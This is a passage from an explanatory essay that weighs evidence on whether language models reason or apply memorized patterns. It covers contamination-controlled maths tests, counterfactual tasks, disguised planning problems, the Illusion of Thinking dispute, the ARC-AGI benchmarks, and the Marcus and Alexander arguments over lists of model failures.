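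Reinforcement learning has produced broader gains. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. An expression such as (a + b) × (c + d) splits the operations evenly between its two sides, while a − (b × (c + d)) puts most of them on the right. After training, models solved problems with more numbers than they had practiced on and used structures they had not seen. They learned shallow, balanced structures first and remained weak at those with most of the operations on the right, even when the depth was the same. Any limit on how models combine skills is therefore unlikely to be a fixed number of steps.

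*Composition-RL* (2026) built training problems from pairs of existing ones, so that a model needed the answer to the first before it could solve the second. Accuracy on chains of three problems rose from 40 to 69 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58 to 78 percent for one with 30 billion. Better accuracy on the individual problems could explain these gains without any improvement in combining them. If the three problems are independent, a model that solves each one 74 percent of the time will solve all three 40 percent of the time, and a model that solves each one 88.5 percent of the time will solve all three 69 percent of the time.

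Failures are ambiguous in the same way. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) removed steps from formal proofs that programs are correct and asked models to restore them. When the whole chain of steps was missing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 17 percent and a version of Qwen 3 under 1 percent. The paper concluded that models rely heavily on local pattern matching. But a model that got each of ten steps right 84 percent of the time would also complete about 17 percent of the proofs, so a low score on long chains doesn't by itself show a limit on a model's ability to combine steps.

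### Texts made of nonsense words

Kambhampati's renaming test suggests that models depend on familiar words, but another experiment shows that they can do a lot without them. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most of the content words in a text with invented ones and asked models to translate it back. One model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". The invented words were unrelated to the originals, so the main clues were grammar, word order and the few ordinary words that remained.

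To rule out recall, the researchers used an ESPN item about American football on the day it appeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly restored "88 receptions for 884 yards" and a one-year contract worth $12 million, but it named the wrong teams and changed a complaint about seven mediocre years into praise for "steady growth". The researchers also used a new Reddit post asking whether a Dutch bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 first guessed that the food was MSG. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", its translation came close to the original, except that it changed pork to beef.

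Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it. Their cases show that a model can recognize a familiar kind of situation from its structure alone, but not how often models succeed, because they published the cases as illustrations ahead of their full results. The football errors are also what one would expect from a system that fills gaps with what usually happens.

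The idiom-library view can explain the contrast with Blocks World. A good library helps much more with translating nonsense, which requires finding a known situation that fits the text, than with planning, which requires assembling a sequence of actions that satisfies strict constraints. But the planning results are from GPT-4 and the translations are from later models, so some of the difference may be due to improvements in the models.

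### Making the objection testable

The objection, as usually stated, can fit almost any result, because a skeptic can credit any success to the right idioms and blame any failure on a missing one. The skeptic could make it testable by predicting that accuracy collapses beyond some number of joined steps, and that larger models of the same kind do not raise that number much. Ordinary mistakes also compound over long chains, so testers would need to check whether accuracy falls well below what compounding alone would cause.

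Skill-Mix gives some early evidence. If mistakes on individual skills only compounded, GPT-4's 94 percent on two skills would imply 83 percent on six. It scored 29, so combining skills added difficulty of its own. That difficulty grew steadily, with the standard score falling by about a quarter for each added skill. In the LLaMA-2 family, scores dropped off at two skills for the 7-billion-parameter model and at three for the 13- and 70-billion ones. These results are few and date from 2023, but they look more like a limit that rises slowly with scale than a fixed one.

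The skeptic could instead predict that models will never produce a new idiom. To test this with Chollet's equation example, developers could remove every worked linear equation from a model's training text, leave in the four arithmetic operations, and see whether the model finds the method, though removing every trace would be difficult. For existing models, testers could check whether a model has produced a technique that was absent from the literature when its training ended and that later proved useful on other problems. Proofs of open problems are an obvious place to look.

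The skeptic has to say what counts as new before seeing the results, because a determined critic can describe nearly any technique as a combination of old parts. If even a learned method for making methods, like the "meta-skill" that Zhao and colleagues found, is just one more idiom, no result could refute the skeptic's prediction.

Research on reasoning models has produced evidence for both sides. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts the sentences these models write into recurring types, such as planning the next step or checking the last one. As its title indicates, it argues that the extra training mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. This is close to what Patel's Skeptic suspected in 2023. But *Composition-RL* cites a controlled experiment with artificial tasks in which training on combined problems brought out new reasoning skills.

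### Human experts also use stored patterns

Believers can reply that human expertise is also largely a stock of patterns. An experienced doctor or programmer recognizes a familiar kind of problem, applies a standard method, and rarely invents a new one. Kambhampati concedes that it is hard to tell memory from reasoning in people too. The interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" may once have tested analysis, but now it mostly shows who has practiced interview questions. The commenter who argued with Skalse concluded from such cases that we should ignore any argument that would also show that humans aren't intelligent.

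The rule is a good one, and it defeats the claim that a mind made of joined patterns can't be intelligent. But it doesn't explain where the patterns come from. Every idiom in the training data was once new, and the first person to use it had nothing to copy. Most people may never invent one, but enough do that the stock keeps growing. A model that could only use existing idioms might match experts at most of their daily work and still depend on people for new methods.

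The reply also leaves out how much experience a learner needs. Chollet says models need a "dense sampling" of everything they are to do, while people who know far less can cope with unfamiliar situations. When the Fast Company interviewer said he would approach an unfamiliar game by thinking of similar situations, Chollet didn't deny that people do this. He answered that models already hold more patterns than a person does but lack the ability to combine them on the fly into a model of the new problem.

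## Tests built to defeat memorization

Chollet's claim that models can't handle unfamiliar situations is hard to test, because the tester has to find something unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet. Researchers mostly use one of four designs. The table gives an example of each and the result each side predicts.

| Design | Example | If the model memorized | If its ability is general |
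|---|---|---|---|
| Change the surface | The same school problem with new names and numbers | The score falls | The score stays the same |
| Change the rules | Addition in base 9 instead of base 10 | The score falls sharply, and the model often gives the base-10 answer | The score stays about the same |
| Write new questions of equal difficulty | A second school mathematics test in the same style | The score falls, most of all for models that can recite the old test | The score stays the same |
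| Use later material | Exams from before and after the end of training | The score drops for the later exams | The date makes no difference |

The third column is about stored answers. Someone who thinks models store methods (the idiom-library objection) expects a model to keep its score when only the numbers change, because the same method still works. Of the four designs, only changing the rules also interferes with stored methods.

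Testing models on new problems doesn't rule out memorized methods. Several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they can't have memorized the answers because the problems hadn't been published. But Olympiad problems draw on techniques that recur from year to year, so the systems could have memorized those techniques from earlier problems.

### School mathematics with new questions and new numbers

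GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, was for years a standard test of reasoning. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, a debate from June 2024, Patel read out a typical problem. In a class of 30 students, one fifth are 12 years old, one third are 13 and one tenth are 11. How many are some other age? The best models got about 95 percent of such problems right. Chollet replied that GSM8K is "a memorization benchmark", because a model can fetch a stored template and fill in the new values.

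Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested whether models had memorized answers to GSM8K. They commissioned GSM1k, a new set of problems meant to match GSM8K in style and difficulty, and gave both sets to leading models. Accuracy was up to 8 percent lower on the new problems, and several families of models did worse on them at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops (squared rank correlation of 0.36), so some models had probably memorized part of GSM8K.

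A model that only looked up answers would have scored close to zero on GSM1k. A model that falls from 90 percent on GSM8K to 82 percent on GSM1k has kept about nine tenths of its score. That is strong evidence against a literal lookup table, but almost no evidence against Chollet's view that models apply memorized templates, because a template would also work on new problems of the same type.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, turned GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in the blanks many times. Every model did worse when only the numbers changed. The researchers also added a clause that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer, and scores fell by as much as 65 percent. In one problem about counting kiwis, some models subtracted the five that were "a bit smaller than average". A system that fits every number into a template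 would make this mistake, so the added clause is a better test of Chollet's view than the new numbers.

Changing only the numbers in a question affects some models much more than others. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how often models made logical errors on GSM8K questions and on versions with different numbers. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, made such errors 6 percentage points more often on the changed versions. The gap was about 1 point for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B, and two other small models did slightly better on the changed versions.

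That result casts doubt on a cruder way of correcting for contamination. *DCR* (2025) estimated how contaminated each model was and reduced its score in proportion. It estimated Qwen2.5-7B's contamination on GSM8K at 36.1 percent, so it reduced the model's score from 59.5 percent to 38.0 percent (59.5 × (1 − 0.361)). But a model that saw a question during training might have answered it correctly anyway. If a third of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers depended on having seen the questions, changing the numbers should have lowered its score by much more than a point.

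These results are from 2024 and 2025, and school problems no longer separate the best models. But the results still show why a small gap on a reworded test needs a different explanation from a large one.

### Arithmetic in base 9 and other altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks that models could already do. The simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 9, each place is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 57 and 26, one adds 7 and 6 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, then writes 4, carries 1 and gets 84. The procedure is the same as in base 10, where the answer would be 83, so a model that has learned addition in general should be able to do both.

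The other tasks followed the same plan. Models had to run programs in "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that it counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. They judged whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops swapped places, and found chords for a guitar with altered tuning. In a logic task, they reasoned from premises that contradicted common sense.

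A model might fail such a task because it ignored the new rule, not because it couldn't apply it. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easy check for each change. For base 9, they asked the model which number comes after a given one, to see whether it carried at the right point.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently and substantially worse than on the familiar versions. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some transferable ability but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual rules. This conclusion is fair, because a model that had only memorized should have done no better than chance on the altered tasks, while one with fully general reasoning should have done nearly as well as on the familiar ones.

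People would also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, because they have had less practice with it. A drop in scores therefore doesn't distinguish models from people unless someone measures its size in both. Altered rules also become familiar once researchers publish them. The dataset in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) pairs ordinary sums with sums in bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16, and includes the answers. Developers can train on material like this, so a high score in base 9 would be weaker evidence against memorization now than it would have been in 2023.

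### Planning problems in disguise

Planning problems with disguised names give the best comparison between old and current models. In tests by Kambhampati's group, GPT-4 solved far fewer Blocks World problems once the researchers disguised the names. The disguise can be as simple as replacing "stack" with "act3" and "on" with "pred7", as *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) does. The rules are unchanged, but nothing in the wording suggests blocks.

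Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a much harder version. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from an international planning competition, including block stacking, running elevators and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Earlier tests of language models had used at most 5 blocks and 16-step plans, but these problems had up to 477 blocks, and some needed more than 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. The researchers also made a version of each problem with random strings in place of all names.

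| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 234 | 234 | 0% |

GPT-4.1's results match what Kambhampati's theory of retrieval predicts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's are close to what a model with a general ability would produce. Scorpion Maidu, which won one track of the 2023 competition, solved only three more disguised problems than Gemini, but it ran on a single processor core and used far less energy.

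Recognizing the disguised domains seems to have helped Gemini little. Its written reasoning shows that it regularly recognized four of the eight, such as Sokoban, from their structure, so a skeptic could attribute its success to recognition. In that case, the disguise should have lowered its score more in the other four. But Gemini solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the unrecognized ones.

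The same results bear on Chollet's argument, in a talk summarized in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, that apparent progress on models' known weaknesses comes from superficial, brittle fixes by human annotators. A fix of that kind for Blocks World should fail when every name is replaced by a random string. However, Gemini still solved fewer of the disguised problems than of the originals, even with much longer chains of reasoning.

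### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

In June 2025, researchers at Apple kept the rules and wording of four puzzles fixed and made the puzzles larger. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A solver who understands the method can apply it to any number of disks.

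The reasoning models did well on small puzzles but failed completely above a certain size. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2 percent of the time and never solved the nine-disk one. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) recounts that the models also wrote less once a puzzle was beyond them, and that they often did worse than ordinary language models on easy puzzles. Many readers took the original study as proof that reasoning models don't reason.

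Critics first responded that the models had reached their output limits. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution takes 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, which was more than these models could write. The limit is a good explanation for failures at 15 disks, but not at eight, where the solution takes only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens.

Compounding mistakes can explain R1's failure at eight disks. If R1 makes each move correctly 99.3 percent of the time, it will finish all 255 moves without an error about 18 percent of the time, which matches its actual score. The same accuracy would give 43 percent for seven disks and 3 percent for nine. A small, constant error rate could therefore produce the apparent collapse, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

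The Apple researchers replied that R1 also failed when they turned off the random choice between likely tokens. That rules out random choice as the main cause, but a model with no randomness can still make a mistake every 150 moves. R1's collapse on two much shorter puzzles, one of 24 moves and one of 11, is stronger evidence for their view. At 99.3 percent accuracy per move, it should have solved the 11-move puzzle 93 percent of the time.

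The 11-move puzzle was River Crossing, in which three pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat and nobody may be with another pair's partner unless their own partner is there. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives every next move, so the solver never has to search, whereas shorter puzzles can require choosing among many moves. This explains why R1 could do better on a longer puzzle. But accepting this explanation means conceding part of Apple's case, because most people would call searching among possible moves reasoning.

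River Crossing had a worse problem, because the original study included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* removed the impossible cases and found that models could solve puzzles with more than 100 pairs. These successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because puzzles that large are solvable only if the boat holds at least four, and one pair can then ferry the others across by repeating the same steps. The same researchers also let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removes the limit on output, but the models still failed at around eight disks.

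*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* describes a further test, in which several models had to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The models clearly knew the method, but programming textbooks often print this program, so the test is weak evidence that they didn't memorize the answer.

Later models can also write out long solutions correctly. Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5, without tools, wrote a correct 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem, longer than the 1,023 moves needed for the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. The elevator problem is easier in that any valid plan counts, but a model that averaged one error every 150 steps would almost never complete a plan that long correctly.

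### How an ARC puzzle works

In all these tests, the experimenter tries to make a familiar task less familiar. Chollet tried to avoid familiar tasks altogether. In 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure how well a system acquires a new skill. Every puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to infer from a few examples.

Each example is a pair of colored grids, an input and the correct output. In an invented puzzle of this style, the first input has three separate blue shapes on a black background, with the largest on the left. The output is identical except that this shape is now red. The change could depend on the shape's position or its size. In the second pair, the leftmost shape is small and stays blue, while a larger one in the opposite corner turns red, which rules out position and leaves size. The solver then gets a new input with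 four shapes and has to produce the whole output grid, with the largest shape red and everything else unchanged.

The puzzle requires no knowledge beyond objects, counting and size, which Chollet says any four- or five-year-old has. He says smart people solve 90 to 95 percent of ARC puzzles, and paid online workers averaged about 85 percent. Patel doubted that these workers were typical of people in general. He also objected that a language model receives a grid as a string of digits, which people would also find hard to read. Chollet replied that the grids are small and easy to write out as a sequence, and that models further trained on some of the puzzles could solve close variations. He inferred that models could read the grids and failed because each rule was new.

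### The 2024 debate and o3

When Patel and Chollet met in June 2024, GPT-4o solved about 5 percent of the puzzles. Patel asked whether language models would be on track for general AI if the biggest one scored 80 percent within a year. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that this would happen but wouldn't rule it out. If it did, he would want to know how, because a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memory. He would change his mind if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the spot to something truly new.

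A system by Jack Cole, built on a language model with only 240 million parameters, had already scored about 35 percent. Chollet pointed out that it had trained on millions of generated puzzles and kept training during the test, adjusting its parameters to each new puzzle. Without the training during the test, he said, it got 1 or 2 percent. He took this as support for his view that a model with fixed parameters can't adapt.

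Six months later, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on 100 puzzles that OpenAI had not seen, making six attempts at each. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, which took 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5 percent. ARC Prize, which runs the test, later estimated the costs at about $27 and $4,560 per puzzle. A person charged about $5. The extra computation cost roughly $450,000 in total, or $38,000 for each of the 12 or so additional puzzles o3 solved.

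These cost figures are rough because o3 had no public price. Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* gave $17 to $20 for the cheaper version, and Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reported about $200 a few months later. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a 390-fold fall in cost per puzzle since then. But making six attempts instead of 1,024 had already cut o3's cost 170-fold, so much of that fall may come from fewer attempts.

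Chollet accepted the result immediately, calling o3 "a genuine breakthrough" that could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. He also disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75 percent of the public training puzzles. That is far fewer puzzles than the millions he had warned of in June, though OpenAI gave no further details. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. The Decoder reported that it scored 41 or 53 percent, depending on how long it reasoned.

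Whether Chollet's expectation failed depends on whether o3 was a language model in the sense he and Patel meant. Chollet thought it wasn't, because he believed it searched through chains of reasoning. He concluded that "architecture is everything" and that nobody could have gotten these results by using more compute on GPT-4. But Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, described o3's predecessor as "just an LLM trained with RL" and said o3 came from scaling up that training. On this account, o3 had no separate search program.

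ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* still usefully lists "base LLMs" and "reasoning systems" separately. Chollet was right that pretraining alone had barely raised scores, but many believers had never claimed that it would. In the June debate, Patel said that many "scale maximalists" also expected to need reinforcement learning or more computation at test time, and thought it would be fairly easy to add these to a large pretrained model. Chollet answered, "It is everything. It is the important part." The believers turned out to be right that someone would soon add the missing part, though Chollet was right that it was needed.

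Patel's question had included a score and a deadline, making it more specific than most exchanges in this debate, but it had no spending limit or definition of a language model. Both omissions mattered because only the $4,560 version passed 80 percent.

### ARC-AGI-2

In the post that announced o3's score, Chollet predicted that o3 would get under 30 percent on the next version, ARC-AGI-2, even with high compute, while a smart person would get over 95. ARC-AGI-2 kept the same format but used puzzles that combined more rules. When it came out in March 2025, Data Phoenix reported estimates of 4 percent for the cheaper o3 and 1 percent for o1-pro. GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored zero. The prediction was correct as far as anyone tested it, and it is one of the few numerical predictions by a skeptic in this debate.

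By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 37.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle. A system that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers reached 54 percent, at about $30 per puzzle. A year later, little room for improvement remained on the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the annual competition passed 85 percent on hidden puzzles. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent, compared with the previous winner's 24.03 percent. These systems had to run offline on limited hardware, so they could not use the largest commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard in twelve hours on four modest graphics processors. Several copies of an open language model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and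 another agent reviewed their solutions.

Very small networks have also done surprisingly well. One with 7 million parameters solved 45 percent of ARC-AGI-1, about nine times GPT-4o's score, and another with only 76,000 parameters solved 20 percent without any pretraining. Both did most of their learning on the test puzzles. These results support Chollet's view that adapting during the test matters more than size. They also weaken the case for ARC as a measure of general intelligence, since few people would call a network with 76,000 parameters generally intelligent.

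Hiding the puzzles gave less protection than ARC Prize had hoped. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, its staff noticed that the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those are the standard ARC colors for those digits, but the prompt contained only digits and never mentioned ARC, so the model must have seen a lot of ARC material in training. ARC Prize concluded that models were probably overfitting to both versions of its test by learning the general style of the puzzles, without having seen the hidden ones. It couldn't tell whether developers had intended this or how much it helped the models.

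### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small video games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and reach it. The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with a strong human player. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that if the human finished in 10 actions and the AI took 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1 percent. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 percent.

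In May 2026, Son's *ARC Prize benchmark reveals AI systems score under 1% on spatial reasoning* contrasted scores of under 1 percent for the best AI systems with 100 percent for humans. The two figures measure different things. The human figure means that people can complete every game, while the AI figure also penalizes wasted moves by squaring the ratio of human actions to AI actions. An AI that finished every level in ten times the human number of actions would therefore score only 1 percent.

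Scores then rose quickly. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported a score of 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 in July. OpenAI objected that the test's harness, the software that connects a model to the games, discarded the model's earlier reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that kept this reasoning and condensed long histories. With that harness, GPT-5.6 finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the second level.

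In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes. With a harness that preserved its reasoning, it scored 99.9 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game. The table shows the scores that Faisal gives for December.

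| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the harness's role. The harness gives a model its own earlier reasoning, much as a person remembers the previous move, but no information about the games. It also doesn't explain the score by itself, since tripling GPT-5.6's 7.8 percent would give only about 23 percent. The standard harness is still better for comparing companies, because every model then works under the same conditions.

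Models can't have stored solutions to the hidden games, so ARC Prize (2026) says the games "can't be memorized". But ARC Prize also relied on hidden puzzles in the first two versions, and later found that models could learn the puzzles' style. Developers had the public games for five months before Astra's result and could have trained models on many similar games. Frieder's entry is informative because he did not train its model on the test games or give it a learned strategy for exploring. The entry kept files of confirmed and rejected rules as it played, and scored 75.56 percent on one graphics processor.

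### Whether the goalposts moved

Much of the change between versions of ARC was fair refinement. Chollet had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022, well before o3, and had said for years that passing ARC would not amount to general intelligence. ARC-AGI-1 was also flawed. Simple programs that tried many combinations of operations had solved up to half of it years earlier, which suggests that many of its puzzles didn't need much intelligence. The third version comes closest to what Chollet set out to measure in 2019, because it measures how much experience a system needs to learn a new task.

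ARC Prize chooses puzzles that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", so a low score at launch mostly reflects how it chose them. The time AI systems take to catch up is more informative. They took five years on ARC-AGI-1, until o3. On ARC-AGI-2, it was just over 20 months before ARC Prize announced that offline systems had passed 85 percent, and on ARC-AGI-3, Astra reached 99.9 percent in just over five months. The thresholds and budgets differ, but a skeptic who expected language-based systems to keep failing at novel tasks would not have predicted these results.

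Astra's result also comes close to meeting the standard Chollet gave Patel in 2024, when he said he would think a system was "on the path to AGI" if he saw it adapt to novelty and pick up new skills efficiently. As recently as March 2026, he said that models had very little ability to recombine what they know. By September, Astra was learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. A skeptic can still point out that moves are only one measure of efficiency, since Astra's run cost about $19,000 and its training used far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. But ARC-AGI-3's designers chose to count moves before they knew the result.

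Chollet has also given a general rule that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This keeps the standard fixed while the tests change, but it sets no deadline, and one new type of puzzle that meets the rule is always enough to postpone the verdict. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, may not fit the rule. Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas. If most people would also find that hard, a low score couldn't show the gap between people and machines that the first three versions were built to measure.

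## Lists of failures and the bets they led to

ARC Prize spends months looking for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. A quicker method is to ask a model questions and publish the ones it gets wrong. Gary Marcus has done this since GPT-2, and arguments over his lists led to some of the few bets in this debate that had a stake, a deadline and a judge.

### Marcus's lists and Alexander's recount

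In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, Marcus (2020) gave GPT-2 the beginnings of short texts to finish. In its completions, adding one trophy to two on a table made a total of five, and a person who grew up in Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of whether a machine can learn to think from data alone. He judged that it had failed and that it was time to consider "investing in different approaches".

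GPT-3 came out a few months later. OpenAI put off requests for access from Marcus and his collaborator Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, so a colleague ran their questions for them. In one, somebody with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) concluded that the model's text was fluent but often badly wrong about the world.

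Marcus and Davis's *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020) lists all 157 tests they ran on GPT-3, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They had designed the questions to be hard and had dropped any that a game built on GPT-3 answered sensibly, without counting how many. They acknowledged that this makes the totals meaningless as a measure of how often GPT-3 fails.

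In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, gave some of the failed prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. The newer model got between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked. He gave it 4.5 out of six on the prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander described a cycle in which a critic finds failures and says the tasks need true intelligence, a bigger model of the same kind then does the tasks, and the critic finds new failures. He added that Marcus could still be right about what models lack, but that none of the published examples showed it.

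Some failures came from the wording of the prompts. The newer model completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Alexander thought this was reasonable, since few Americans would tell each other that they speak fluent English. When he asked for the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model answered English.

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, granted that AI systems had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but denied that their underlying fault, the lack of a model of the world, had gone away. He cared about whether the same kinds of error recurred, and named six, including errors in physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects. Davis had just tried a popular new prompt that tells a model to think step by step, asking GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3 answered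 nine months, after listing a few hours for the burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow.

Davis and Marcus then reran their list on the newer model and reported the results in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022). The model passed 40 of 80 tests, or 50 percent, compared with 45 percent in 2020. Its answers were less bizarre, but some had gotten worse. Asked how many frogs were on a log after two of six left and three joined, the 2020 model correctly answered seven, but the 2022 model answered five. Davis and Marcus pointed out that Alexander couldn't have noticed such changes because he had retested only past failures.

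This criticism is correct, and the effect can be large. GPT-3 samples partly at random from likely words, so it may get a question wrong on one try and right on the next. If it had a 45 percent chance of passing each question, retesting six failures would produce at least four successes about a quarter of the time, even if the model had not improved. The true frequency is probably lower, because some questions are harder than others. But the rerun was also too small to show that little had changed. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the results are compatible with anything from a 9-point decline to an 18-point gain. The strict marking also hid some progress, since one answer failed only because it suggested asking a waiter for a fork to eat soup.

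GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that it answered all 15 prompts correctly. Some commenters suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on these prompts. One replied that the published posts contained GPT-3's wrong answers, which would hardly teach a model the right ones. This is only partly true, because Alexander had also printed the newer model's correct answers and marked them with ticks. Someone else gave a better reply by rewording a couple of the examples and finding that GPT-4 did just as well.

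The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each larger model would fix the blunders of the last. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he added that even if this happened, it would not show that models were approaching general intelligence. He is right that it would not prove this, but if a model's failure counts as evidence for the skeptics, a later model's success at the same task has to count against them at least a little.

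### What a sample can prove

Gwern objects to such lists because sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A model that writes the correct sum of two ten-digit numbers almost certainly didn't guess it. One that gets the sum wrong might succeed with a clearer prompt, a few solved examples or different settings for choosing words.

Repeating a prompt helps somewhat in judging whether a model can do a task. A model that answers correctly with probability p will fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Ten straight failures practically rule out a 70 percent success rate, but a model that is right 10 percent of the time would fail all ten tries more than a third of the time. Repeating one prompt also can't show how the model would do with a better one. Successes aren't always proof of ability either, since a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question or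 remember a published answer.

When a claim is about reliability, failures are stronger evidence than successes. A single wrong answer disproves the claim that a model is always right, while a model with a 3 percent error rate will still give 100 right answers in a row about one time in 20. A list of failures is therefore good evidence for Marcus's main complaint, that these systems "aren't stable or trustworthy", but poor evidence against Alexander's claim that abilities missing from one model would appear in a later one.

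This difference also kept Marcus and Alexander from agreeing on a bet. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of reasoning failures within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

Alexander thought he and Marcus really disagreed about where the improvement would stop. If GPT-2 could answer 20 percent of all reasoning questions and GPT-3 could answer 40, he asked, why shouldn't some later model answer 100? Marcus's lists of failures include no reason why it shouldn't. But improvement from one model to the next doesn't show where the improvement will end, and Alexander himself thought the chance that scaling up such networks would produce world models was close to 50-50.

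### What a skeptic has to add

A failure counts against scaling only if better prompts, more tries and larger models won't remove it. To show this, a skeptic first has to report every question tried, including the ones the model got right, and let someone who wants the model to succeed write some of the prompts.

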